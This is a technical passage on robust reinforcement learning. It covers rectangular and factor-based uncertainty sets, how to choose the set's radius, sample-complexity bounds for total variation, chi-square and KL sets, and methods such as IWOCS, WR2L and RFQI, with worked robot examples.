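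| | Left turn | Right turn | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| t = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| t = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Rectangular worst case | 0.3 (t = 0.3) | 0.3 (t = 0.7) | 0.6 |

The expected number of successes is 1 in every possible environment. The robust Bellman equation takes the minimum separately in each state, with t = 0.3 for the left turn and t = 0.7 for the right turn, which gives 0.6. In Grand-Clément's terms, this replaces the true set of environments with its rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The 0.6 is a valid lower bound, but it can lead to a bad decision. If another route gave 0.8 expected successes in every environment, a planner using this bound would choose it, even though the original route is better for every value of t.

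The loss arises because a value of t that makes one turn less likely to succeed makes the other more likely to succeed. If both turns succeeded with probability t, the lowest total would be 0.6 for both a fixed t and the rectangular set. Treating the states separately causes no loss when the same parameter value is the worst in every state, as very low friction may be for a robot that only has to walk forwards.

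If the load can slide between the turns, 0.6 is the right answer. An adversary that sees the current state and can choose again at every step can produce every kernel in the rectangular extension, so a link between states does not limit its choices.

Changes over time can do harm even if the adversary has to choose them before seeing the state. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent moves between states A and B and earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. From either state, it goes to A with probability λ and to B otherwise. The agent starts in A, and the discount factor is 0.9. The return is at least 4.98 if λ stays constant, but an adversary that can alternate λ between 0 and 1 can make the agent change state at every step and earn nothing.

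This distinction does not separate the two families of methods. RARL's forces change from step to step, and the kernels in a rectangular set may too. Domain randomization, EPOpt and M2TD3 train mostly on parameters that stay fixed for an episode.

### Learning the hidden number

If a parameter stays fixed, a policy with memory can infer its value from past transitions. In the earlier example, one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Suppose now that p is either 0 or 1 for the whole run, the good state gives a reward of 1, and the agent returns to the start after reaching either state. With γ = 0.9, a policy that tosses a coin to choose its action every time has a guaranteed return of 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin only for the first choice, observes which state it reaches, and then always takes the action that leads to the good state has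 a guaranteed return of 4.29. Knowing p from the start would give 4.74.

For such problems, Wang and colleagues propose a policy that explores first and then exploits what it has found, and prove that its return approaches the best achievable as γ approaches 1. If p could change at every step, the first observation would be useless, and tossing a coin every time would again be optimal.

### Why general sets are hard

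Rectangular sets can overstate the danger, which computing the worst case over the true set would avoid. However, *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) recounts a 2013 result by Wiesemann and colleagues that finding the best robust policy over a general set is strongly NP-hard. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers involved are small.

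Even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and colleagues that uses a map of places joined by one-way roads. The agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever it is at home, where it starts. The uncertainty set contains all kernels under which the agent moves along the roads and, for each place, the probabilities of entering it from all the places on the map add up to 1.

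The adversary tries to keep the agent away from home for as long as possible. The extra condition limits the average time between visits home to at most n, the number of places. The return reaches its lowest possible value, 1/(1 − γⁿ), only if the agent can make a round trip that visits every place exactly once. With five places and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 2.44 if such a trip exists and higher if it does not. Computing the worst-case return would therefore determine whether such a trip exists, which is an NP-hard problem.

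The extra condition links the states, because a higher probability of entering a place from one neighbour leaves less for the others. Without this condition, the set would be rectangular and the problem easy. If the map had a loop that never leads home, the adversary would send the agent into it, and the return would be 1. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that non-rectangular sets also lack the contracting Bellman update that makes robust value iteration converge.

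### Factor-based sets

Goyal and Grand-Clément object that rectangular sets allow no relation between transition probabilities in different states. They propose sets in which a few shared factors drive all the transitions:

P(s' | s, a) = u₁(s, a) w₁(s') + … + u_r(s, a) w_r(s')

Each factor w is an uncertain distribution over next states, and the weights u are known. For example, the next condition of a machine might follow one distribution on ordinary days and another on days with a power fault. The chance of a fault depends on the machine's current condition and on how hard the operator runs it. Both distributions are uncertain, but each is the same for all states and actions.

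If the reward does not depend on the next state, each factor affects the Bellman equation only through the average value of the next state under w, so the worst version of a factor is the same for every state and action. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and two factors, each round of value iteration needs two minimisations instead of 10,000.

This also means that factor-based sets do not reduce the caution. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that, under the same condition on rewards, a policy has the same worst-case return over a factor-based set as over its rectangular extension. In the delivery robot example, raising t hurts the robot at one turn and helps it at the other, and a factor-based set that meets the condition cannot contain such a conflict. If rewards may depend on the next state, the conflict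 can return, and evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor, by a proof that Grand-Clément found with the help of ChatGPT.

### Limiting how often or how fast the environment changes

Another way to reduce caution is to restrict what the step-by-step adversary can do over time. Grand-Clément describes a model called "lightning does not strike twice", in which the kernel may deviate from the nominal one at most k times in a run. The robot that can walk or sprint has a guaranteed return of 10 when every step may be bad. If only one step in the run can be bad, the guarantee rises to 14.6, and the best policy is to walk until the bad step has occurred and then sprint.

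The calculation stays easy because the number of deviations so far becomes part of the state. However, the robot has to know that number, and normally it cannot, because it sees whether it fell but not whether the probability of falling was 0.1 or 0.2.

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) instead lets the adversary change the environment parameters only slightly at each step. The method modifies RARL and M2TD3 so that they search for harmful parameters only near the current ones. If friction can change by at most 0.01 per step, for example, crossing Walker's range from 4.0 to 0.1 takes at least 390 steps.

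For the delivery robot, the lowest expected number of successes falls gradually as the limit on how far t can move between the turns rises. It is 1.0 with a limit of zero, 0.9 with a limit of 0.1, and 0.6, the rectangular answer, with a limit of 0.4.

The current parameters then affect what can happen next, so the policy may need them as an input. This is reasonable for a quantity the robot can measure, such as battery voltage. Floor friction is harder to measure, and a policy that isn't given it has to infer it from the robot's recent movements.

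### Solving a series of fixed environments

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, approach the problem from the side of fixed parameters. Their method, IWOCS (Incremental Worst-Case Search), never trains a policy against a moving adversary. It builds up a short list of bad environments and trains an ordinary policy for each:

1. Train a policy in one environment and estimate Q(s, a), the best return that can follow action a in state s.
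2. For each state and action, take the lowest Q among the environments on the list. The candidate policy picks the action for which this lowest value is highest.
3. Search the whole set for the fixed environment in which the candidate does worst.
4. If the candidate's return there matches the predicted one, stop. Otherwise, train a policy for that environment, add the environment to the list and go back to step 2.

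The procedure relies on two facts about (s, a)-rectangular sets. First, as described earlier, the worst case is the same whether the environment is fixed or chosen again at each step. Second, the best worst-case return that a policy can achieve equals the lowest optimal return among the environments in the set. One can therefore search for the most difficult environment without solving a two-player game.

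Each new environment can only lower the values in step 2, so these values converge, but not necessarily to the true robust values. For a rectangular set, they are never below the true values because the list contains only part of the set, so they are optimistic and provide no guarantee.

In a small grid world with three corridors, wind could blow the agent back with probability α, α³ or α⁶, depending on the corridor. The uncertainty set contained 25 settings of α between 0 and 0.5. IWOCS found the worst α after two rounds and reached the same value as robust value iteration.

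For simulated robots, Zouitine and colleagues used neural networks and a standard learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). A network's estimate of Q can be badly wrong in states absent from its training data, so they ignored estimates in unfamiliar states. Where no estimate was usable, the robot used a policy trained with domain randomization. They used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the worst environment, and a plain grid in a second version.

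They tested the method on 11 problems from Tanabe and colleagues' comparison, with the same total number of training steps. The scores below measure worst-case return, scaled so that TD3 trained only at the standard parameters scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. The medians come from the published scores for the 11 problems.

| Problem | Domain randomization | RARL, adapted | IWOCS, evolutionary search | IWOCS, grid search |
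|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 parameters | 0.87 | 0.61 | 6.34 | 6.52 |
| Walker, 3 parameters | 0.65 | −0.10 | 2.10 | 2.33 |
| HalfCheetah, 3 parameters | 1.10 | −0.13 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Ant, 2 parameters | 0.02 | −1.32 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| Mean of all 11 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| Median of all 11 | 0.73 | −0.05 | 1.12 | 1.18 |

IWOCS looks about twice as good as M2TD3 on the mean, but much of that lead comes from the two Hopper problems. Its advantage on the median problem is 12 to 18 per cent. On the nine problems other than Ant, IWOCS also had a higher average return than both M2TD3 and domain randomization.

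On Ant, the four-legged robot, IWOCS did much worse than M2TD3. IWOCS trains a separate policy for each bad environment, so it depends on a policy being able to learn in each one. Zouitine and colleagues suspect that the policy for Ant's worst environment learns little because near-zero mass and friction make the robot's movements too chaotic.

The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of solving fixed environments, because IWOCS used SAC, which is known to give some local robustness by itself, while M2TD3 builds on TD3. The sets of masses and friction values are not rectangular, so the two facts behind the procedure do not strictly apply. On a humanoid robot that had to stand up, the runs did not all settle on the same worst environment.

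### Which set suits which deployment

A warehouse robot that carries one crate per trip doesn't know the crate's mass, but the mass stays constant during the trip. A set of fixed parameters describes this well, and a policy with memory can adapt after the first few steps. Battery voltage and joint temperature change slowly, so a limit on the speed of change is more realistic. Gusts of wind and patches of ice can change the dynamics at any step, so they require a rectangular set or an adversary that chooses a new force at each step.

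Whether the adversary should see the action depends on what changes the dynamics. A gust of wind does not depend on the torque the robot has just chosen, so an s-rectangular set is enough. A worn gear, however, may slip more under high torque than under low torque, and if the designer does not know how slip at one torque relates to slip at another, an (s, a)-rectangular set is the safer choice.

Step-by-step sets also suit a simulator that omits variables affecting the real environment, a case for which Wang and colleagues recommend an adversary with memory. For example, a motor may weaken as it heats up from heavy use, but the state doesn't include its temperature. The same posture and torque then lead to different movements at different times. A single fixed kernel cannot describe this, but a rectangular set covers it if every next-state distribution stays within the set.

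A robot may face errors of both kinds. Kim and Sreenath therefore combine a KL set for each step with a collection of simulated environments with different physical parameters. The KL set is meant to cover local errors, and the collection covers the case where the simulator is wrong as a whole.

### Are rectangular sets too cautious?

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* argues that real problems rarely satisfy rectangularity and that assuming it produces overly conservative policies. The delivery robot example shows that this criticism can be justified. When parameters are known to stay fixed, a rectangular set may include combinations that no real environment could produce.

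Grand-Clément and colleagues defend rectangular sets by proving that s-rectangular and (s, a)-rectangular sets are the only ones for which a Bellman equation gives the worst-case return of every policy under any rewards. When rewards don't depend on the next state, a Bellman equation can also work for other sets, but each of those sets gives the same worst-case returns as some rectangular set. Anyone who wants a less cautious answer has to give up the Bellman equation or add information to the state, as with the limits on change.

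The defence is strongest when the designer needs a proved bound and does not know how the environment will change. It is weaker when the designer knows that a parameter is constant, because the rectangular calculation does not use that knowledge. Testing can show how much this might matter for a given policy. The rectangular bound is a lower bound on the policy's return in the worst fixed environment, and the lowest return in any fixed environment tested is an upper bound, apart from sampling noise. If the two bounds are close, a more elaborate set could raise the guarantee for that policy only slightly. For the delivery robot the bounds are 0.6 and 1.0, so modelling the link between the turns would be worth the effort.

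## How large should the set of kernels be, and how much data does the guarantee need?

A worst-case bound covers only the kernels within the radius that the designer chose. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this radius a "robustness budget". Unlike a limit on mass or friction, the radius has no direct physical meaning, so one that sounds small can admit drastic changes, and even one that sounds large can exclude trivial changes.

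### What a radius includes

Suppose one simulator moves an object by exactly 1.00 metres and another by exactly 1.01 metres. They are the same for most purposes, but the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, because landing at 1.00 has probability 1 in one simulator and 0 in the other. The KL divergence is infinite because its formula divides by the probability that one simulator gives to the other's outcome, which is zero. Only the Wasserstein distance, which is 0.01, reflects how close the two positions are. If the second simulator moved the object by 100 metres, the Wasserstein distance would rise to 99 and the other two would stay the same.

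A KL set around a deterministic kernel contains only that kernel, because any probability q of landing elsewhere adds an infinite term, q ln(q/0), to the divergence. Raising the radius from 0.1 to 10 therefore changes neither the policy nor the bound, and the "robust" policy has no protection against changes in the dynamics.

A total variation set with a radius of 0.1 oddly includes a kernel that moves the object 100 metres away one time in ten, but excludes the one that always moves it by 1.01 metres. Including the 1.01-metre kernel requires a radius of at least 1, and a set with a radius of 1 includes every kernel.

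Some designers add random noise to the simulator to avoid infinite distances. Every distance except Wasserstein then depends on the amount of noise, as with the sliding block. The table compares the same two simulators with normally distributed noise in the final position.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Total variation | KL | Chi-square | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 0.01 |
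| 0.01 metres | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 metres | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Rounding has a similar effect. Methods that store a value for every state need a finite list of states, so a program might round positions to the nearest 5 centimetres. Both simulators then put the object in the same state, and all four distances are 0.

A Wasserstein radius is easier to interpret because it is in the same unit as the distance between states. But a radius of 0.01 metres covers both an object that always lands 1 centimetre off and one that lands a full metre off one time in a hundred. Walker's state mixes positions and velocities, so the designer must also decide what change in velocity is equivalent to a centimetre. The Wasserstein distance also depends on the definition used. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* allows the distance moved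 to be raised to a power, and with a power of 2 the two simulators are 0.0001 apart.

Designers who know which physical changes to expect can run the simulator at the extremes of friction and mass, measure how far the next-state distributions move, and use the largest distance as the radius. If the simulator is deterministic, this gives a useful radius only for the Wasserstein distance. The set will also contain many kernels that no combination of friction and mass could produce.

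### Estimation error and future change

The real kernel can differ from the nominal one because engineers estimated the nominal kernel from too little data, or because the environment changed after training. Engineers can use the data to calculate the radius needed to cover estimation error, but they have to use judgement to choose the radius for future change.

Grand-Clément describes an uncertainty set as all the kernels that are plausible given a dataset, and links this to percentile guarantees. If the set has a 95 per cent chance of containing the kernel that produced the data, a bound that holds for every kernel in the set holds for that kernel with at least 95 per cent confidence.

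Suppose engineers record 1,000 steps of the walking robot, and it stays upright in 900 of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the true probability of staying upright is within 0.043 of 0.9 with 95 per cent confidence, so a total variation radius of 0.043 is enough. With 100,000 steps, the radius shrinks to 0.0043, because the error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

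Covering the whole kernel is much harder when there are many possible next states. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 1,000 samples of each state-action pair, the standard inequality for whole distributions gives a radius of 0.59, which allows the adversary to redirect more than half of the probability at every step.

Theoretical allowances of this kind are often larger than necessary. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) compared one with simulated errors in estimates of worst-case reward for one-step decisions. Both shrank at about the expected rate as the sample size grew, but at every sample size the allowance was at least 2.79 times the error that 95 per cent of simulated runs stayed within.

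An alternative is to choose the radius by testing. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) does this for a purchasing problem in which each unit of shortage costs 20 times as much as a unit bought in advance. For each candidate radius, it computes the best decision and its worst-case cost, then checks on separate data how often this bound holds. If no candidate reaches the target frequency, it keeps doubling the largest radius until one does. It sets no upper limit that shrinks to zero as data accumulate, because such a limit could rule out the radius needed to cover a persistent error in the model.

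Testing on separate data can show that a simulator is wrong about today's robot, but not how worn the robot's joints will be in two years. Panaganti and Kalathil therefore treat the radius of the set of kernels as a design parameter, and their algorithm learns only the nominal kernel from data.

With total variation, a designer can add the allowances for estimation error and future change. If the estimate and the future kernel are within 0.043 and 0.1 of the training kernel, respectively, the future kernel is within 0.143 of the estimate. For the walking robot, with its reward of 2.8 per step and discount factor of 0.9, this radius guarantees a return of 8.8. With 100,000 recorded steps, the guarantee rises to 9.9. More data can bring it closer to 10, the guarantee for a known nominal kernel, but the designer can raise it further only by allowing for less future change. Wasserstein distances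 can be added in the same way, but KL and chi-square divergences cannot.

### Choosing a radius that is too large or too small

To see the harm an oversized set can do, suppose the robot can also stand still, which earns 0.7 per step and has no risk of a fall under any kernel in the set. The designer again gives sprinting twice the radius it gives walking.

| Radius for walking | Radius for sprinting | Best choice | Guaranteed return | Return in the simulator |
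|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Sprint | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | Sprint | 13.9 | 16.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | Walk | 11.9 | 14.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | Walk | 10.0 | 14.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Walk | 7.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | Stand still | 7.0 | 7.0 |

With the smallest sets, the policy stays the same and only the guarantee falls. Switching to walking lowers the return in the simulator by 1.6 points. In the last row, the robot stops moving to guard against floors it may never encounter, which lowers its return in the simulator by more than half.

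The danger of a radius that is too small is harder to see. A designer who chooses the second row gets a sprinting robot with a guaranteed return of 13.9. But if the real floor makes the robot fall with probability 0.32 per step when it sprints, the return is 8.8. The calculation was correct, but the guarantee does not apply because the real kernel lies outside the set.

The designer can make this weakness easier to see by computing bounds for the same policy at several radii. For walking, the bounds are 11.9 at a radius of 0.05, 10.0 at 0.1 and 7.6 at 0.2. A buyer who doubts that 0.1 is enough can then see what is guaranteed if the error is twice as large.

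Results from investment decisions suggest that a moderate error in the radius need not do much harm. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025) computes a radius from market data and multiplies it by different factors. The gap to the best achievable result stayed fairly stable for moderate radii and widened when the radius became too large. Robot control is different, however, because a walking robot can fail completely after only just crossing a threshold.

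In theory, the price of a larger set also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate one kernel from each recorded episode and give all of these kernels equal weight. Their Wasserstein set contains other ways of weighting possible kernels, so its radius measures distance between distributions over kernels, not between next-state distributions. They prove that a set of radius α lowers a policy's value, compared with its average over the estimated kernels, by at most

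α × β γ R_max / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward and β is a constant. If R_max is 1, the factor multiplying αβ is 90 for γ = 0.9 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99. A radius that is harmless over a short horizon can therefore be very costly over a long one, although the formula is only an upper limit on the loss.

### How many samples a simulator must supply

After the designer fixes the radius, an algorithm must still learn the nominal kernel at the centre of the set. The simplest theory assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The standard procedure draws N next states for every state-action pair, estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency, puts a set of the chosen radius around the estimate, and runs robust value iteration.

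The sample complexity is the number of samples that the procedure needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy. The bounds use these symbols:

- S is the number of states and A the number of actions, so the total number of samples is N × S × A.
- γ is the discount factor. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter.
- σ is the radius, in whichever distance defines the set.
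- ε is the accuracy. The policy's worst-case return must be within ε of the best achievable worst-case return from every starting state.
- δ is the probability that the procedure fails to reach this accuracy.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formulas below omit constant and logarithmic factors, including the dependence on δ. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which ignores changes in the kernel, needs about SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) samples. The number grows with SA because each state-action pair needs its own samples, and with the horizon 1 / (1 − γ) because small errors have more time to accumulate. Halving the permitted error ε quadruples it.

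All the samples come from the nominal environment, so collecting more of them cannot show whether the deployment environment lies in the set.

Panaganti and Kalathil obtained the following bounds:

| Set | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Total variation | S²A / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) |
| Chi-square | (1 + 2σ) S²A / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) |
| KL | S²A × exp(C/(1 − γ)) / (σ² (1 − γ)⁴ ε²) |

In the KL bound, C depends on the problem and is at least 2, so for γ = 0.99 the exponential factor alone is at least e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. The total variation bound is far smaller but still impractical. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it gives 10¹⁵ samples even without its constants, which would take about 32 years to generate at a million samples per second.

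The factor S² came from the method of proof, which had to control the error for every possible list of state values at once. Panaganti and Kalathil did not know whether robust learning really required it. A year later, *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* removed one factor of S for tasks that last exactly H steps and whose nominal kernel may differ from step to step. The basic bound for total variation is SAH⁵/ε², against a minimum of SAH⁴/ε² for ordinary learning. The bounds for the other sets multiply SAH⁵/ε² by these factors:

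| Set | Additional factor |
|---|---|
| Chi-square | (1 + σ)² / (√(1 + σ) − 1)² |
| KL | 1 / (σ² p²), where p is the smallest positive transition probability |
| Wasserstein | (B + σ)² / σ², where B is the largest distance between two states |

The Wasserstein result was the first of its kind, and the table gives it for distances not raised to a power. All three factors grow without limit as the radius approaches zero. At a chi-square radius of 0.1, the factor is about 508. A set with zero radius contains only the nominal kernel and should need no more data than ordinary learning, so these bounds must be loose for small radii.

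### Why total variation is cheap and chi-square expensive

Shi and colleagues settled the question for total variation. They proved that

SA / ((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ) ε²)

samples are enough, and that for almost every radius no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer on all problems. This is never more than the cost of ordinary learning. In the example with 1,000 states, ordinary learning needs about 10¹⁰ samples and robust learning with a radius of 0.1 about 10⁹. At a million samples per second, the robust problem takes 17 minutes instead of the 32 years implied by the earlier bound, again leaving out constants.

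Robust learning can be cheaper because the adversary makes the states more alike. From any state, it can send the agent to the worst state with probability σ. The highest value therefore satisfies

V_max ≤ 1 + γ [ (1 − σ) V_max + σ V_min ]

which limits the difference between the highest and lowest values to 1/(1 − γ + γσ). For γ = 0.99, that limit is 100 without an adversary and about 9 with a radius of 0.1. A narrower range of values means less random variation in each estimate, so fewer samples are enough. The saving comes from an easier goal. Long-term differences between states matter less to an agent that expects to lose its position within about ten steps.

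For chi-square sets, the best bounds are more recent. Chen and colleagues report that

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) × (1 + max(√σ, σ)/(1 − γ))

samples are enough, and that the hardest problems require at least

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) × (1 + σ/(1 − γ))

The lower bound replaces one from 2023 that, oddly, fell and then rose as the radius grew. Under the new bound, learning with a chi-square set never takes less data than ordinary learning, and for a radius of 1 and γ = 0.99 it takes about 100 times as much.

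Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the shapes of the sets. An error in the estimated centre of a total variation set causes an error of about the same size in the worst case. A chi-square set can magnify the error because its shape depends on its centre.

For example, suppose the robot falls with probability 0.01, and staying upright is worth 10. There is a 37 per cent chance that 100 samples include no falls, in which case the estimated probability of falling is 0. The next table shows how much this error raises the estimated value of the next state, using the radii from the earlier comparison of distances.

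| | True kernel | Estimate with no falls | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 9.90 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| Worst case, total variation 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.00 | 0.10 |
| Worst case, chi-square 0.111 | 9.57 | 10.00 | 0.43 |
| Worst case, KL 0.0444 | 9.48 | 10.00 | 0.52 |

If the estimated kernel assigns zero probability to a fall, so does every kernel in a chi-square or KL set around it. These sets therefore understate the risk in the situation where the designer wanted protection.

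### The 2026 result for KL sets

Because KL sets are so sensitive to rare outcomes, their sample complexity depends on p, the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. Before November 2026, the best upper bound was SA / (p (1 − γ)⁴ ε²). For γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this bound is 10,000 times the number of samples ordinary learning needs, even when the radius is almost zero.

Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, proved a bound that shrinks with the radius. For σ below 1, the cost of ordinary learning increases by at most the factor

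1 + min( e^(σ/p), √σ/p, 1/p ) + √σ/(1 − γ)

They also proved that, for radii from 1 − γ up to ln(1/p), the hardest problems cost at least

max( 1, σe^σ/(1 − γ), σ²(1 − γ)/p )

times as much as ordinary learning. The next table evaluates the bounds for all three sets with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01. A range runs from the lower bound to the upper bound. The figures are rough because the formulas leave out constants.

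| Radius | Total variation | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 to 11 | 1 to 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 11 to 33 | 11 to 64 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 51 to 72 | 82 to 142 |

A radius of 0.1 permits different changes under each distance, so the sets compared in each row are not equally cautious. A designer should therefore choose the distance based on which changes are plausible, not choose total variation simply because its column has the lowest numbers. The table shows how much data each choice requires.

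When the KL radius is at least ln(1/p), the adversary can make the worst possible next state certain, as long as the nominal kernel gives that state some probability. With p = 0.01, this happens at a radius of 4.6, and increasing it further has no effect. The agent then only needs to learn which outcomes can occur, not how likely they are. About SA/p samples are enough for this, or roughly 100 per state-action pair, regardless of ε. Learning again takes few samples, but the policy treats the worst possible outcome of each action as certain.

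Wang and colleagues closed much of the gap between the upper and lower bounds, but it remains wide for very rare outcomes. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.00001 and a radius of 0.05, the lower bound is about 5 times the amount of data ordinary learning needs, and the upper bound is about 22,000 times that amount. The bounds are therefore little help in estimating how much data a robot with rare but serious failures needs.

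All these bounds apply to problems with a finite number of states. If each of Walker's 17 state variables took only ten values, there would be 10¹⁷ states, too many to sample even once each.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

A simulator can start a robot in mid-fall as easily as upright, but a real robot's log contains only the situations the robot encountered. An offline learning algorithm has to work from that log and cannot collect more data, so the theory needs a coverage condition.

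Shi and colleagues assume that every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction μ_min of the data. The factor SA in their bounds then becomes 1/μ_min. If 10,000 pairs appear equally often, μ_min is 1/10,000 and the bounds require as much data as with a simulator. If one pair makes up only a millionth of the data, they require 100 times more. If a pair never appears, μ_min is zero and the result provides no guarantee.

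Data that covers every pair is hard to collect, because an operator who keeps a robot safe prevents the falls and near-falls that the log would need to include. Ghosh, Atia and Wang note in *ORVIT* that other offline methods need good coverage only of what the best robust policy would do, so the dataset need not cover obviously bad actions. But this condition is hard to check in advance, because the best robust policy is what the algorithm is supposed to find.

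### Learning by online interaction

In online learning, the agent collects its own data by acting in the training environment, so it must reach a state to learn about it. Robustness makes this exploration problem worse. The agent's data come from the nominal kernel, but its goal depends on the worst kernel in the set, which may lead to states it rarely visits in training. Ghosh and colleagues call this an "information deficit". For example, a robot that almost never slips in training gets little practice at recovering, yet its worst-case return may depend on how well it recovers.

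With total variation sets, the adversary can send the agent to states that are unreachable in training. KL and chi-square sets rule this out because they contain only transitions that the nominal kernel already permits. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) point out in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* that without such a restriction, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially. The restriction therefore makes KL sets easier to learn online, although it also makes a KL set around a deterministic simulator useless.

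Earlier online methods for total variation often assumed a fail state, a known bad outcome to which the adversary sends the agent whenever it can. If a fallen robot earns nothing for the rest of the run, the method needs no data on what happens after a fall. This assumption is reasonable only if the robot cannot get up. Another approach assumes a limit on how many times more often the worst kernel visits any state than the training environment does. If the limit is 50, a state that the worst kernel visits half of the time must come up at least 1 per cent of the time in training. An engineer who does not know the worst kernel can't easily verify this.

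ORVIT, an algorithm for tasks of H steps, needs neither assumption. Before each episode, it estimates the nominal kernel from all the transitions collected so far and computes robust values, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It then takes the actions with the highest totals and adds the new transitions to its data. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries an action more often, so the agent explores less over time.

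With chi-square sets, ORVIT needs about H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε² samples, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that no online algorithm can do substantially better on every problem. With KL sets, their upper bound is about

H⁵ e^(2H²) SA / (p ε²)

where p is the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy. Their lower bound has no exponential factor. For a task of only ten steps, that factor is e²⁰⁰, so the upper bound says nothing useful about how long a real robot would have to train. The experiments were on two small problems, a gambling game and a walk across a frozen lake, where the learned policies held up well under large changes in the transition probabilities.

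## Does the guarantee survive when neural networks are used?

The guarantees described so far apply to problems with finitely many states, where a program can store a value for each state and check the robust Bellman equation at every one. Walker's states are continuous, so deep reinforcement learning uses a critic network to estimate the value of any state. Training adjusts the critic until its estimates roughly satisfy the equation on recorded steps.

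A critic V can still provide a guarantee. Suppose that in every state V(s) is at most e higher than the policy's reward plus γ times the worst-case average of V at the next state. The policy's worst-case return from s is then at least

V(s) − e / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1, this subtracts 10 points. But e must cover every state, including those that training never reached, while training only measures an average error over recorded steps.

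A program also has to approximate the worst-case average itself. As before, an imperfect search for harmful next states overestimates this average, and a badly chosen dual variable underestimates it, which is safe.

### Searching simulator parameters within a distance

Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep an adversary that searches over simulator parameters, but limit it by the distance between kernels instead of by hand-chosen ranges. When they first let the adversary train a neural network as the transition model, the network produced impossible physics, such as a pole whose angle changed while its angular velocity did not. Their method, WR2L, therefore changes only quantities such as friction, density and joint damping, so that the simulator still computes the motion.

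Ideally, the squared Wasserstein distance from the reference simulator would stay below a limit ε for every state and action. With continuous states this means infinitely many conditions, so WR2L limits the average distance over states and actions that a randomly acting policy produces. It then approximates this average by a quadratic formula:

½ (φ − φ₀)ᵀ H (φ − φ₀) ≤ ε

Here φ is the list of parameters, φ₀ is the list of their reference values, and H is a matrix that describes how quickly the distance grows as the parameters change. If there is only one parameter, and H = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, it can differ from its reference value by at most 0.2. With several parameters, the formula allows large changes in those that hardly affect the motion and only small changes in the others.

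WR2L estimates H once, before training. In each round, it perturbs the parameters at random to estimate which direction lowers the return, then moves them in that direction towards the edge of the permitted region. It then trains the policy at the new parameters with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to TRPO.

Abdullah and colleagues tested the policies on 1,000 simulated robots, varying all 11 parameters of Hopper or all 21 of HalfCheetah. WR2L's returns clustered around 3,000 on Hopper and 4,500 on HalfCheetah. Ordinary PPO's returns clustered around 1,000 on Hopper and were spread almost evenly on HalfCheetah. The Hopper result held even when the adversary had changed only friction and torso density during training. Raising ε from 0.005 to 0.03 widened the range of HalfCheetah bodies on which the policy did well.

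No theorem in the paper bounds the return. Its two propositions concern the estimates of H and of the harmful direction. Averaging the squared distance also makes the set much looser than the ideal one, since one state-action pair in a hundred may have a squared distance of 100ε if the others do not change. A hopper that acts at random soon falls over, so the average reflects little of how the dynamics change in mid-stride.

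### Learning the dual variable from recorded data

Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), which Panaganti, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (2022), uses the dual formula for total variation. It learns from a fixed dataset and assumes a fail state with value 0, the lowest possible. The worst-case average for radius σ is then

max over α of { E₀[min(V, α)] − σα }

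With a finite list of states, a program can find the best α for each state and action separately. RFQI instead trains a function α(s, a) that predicts it for all of them. The algorithm alternates between two fitting problems:

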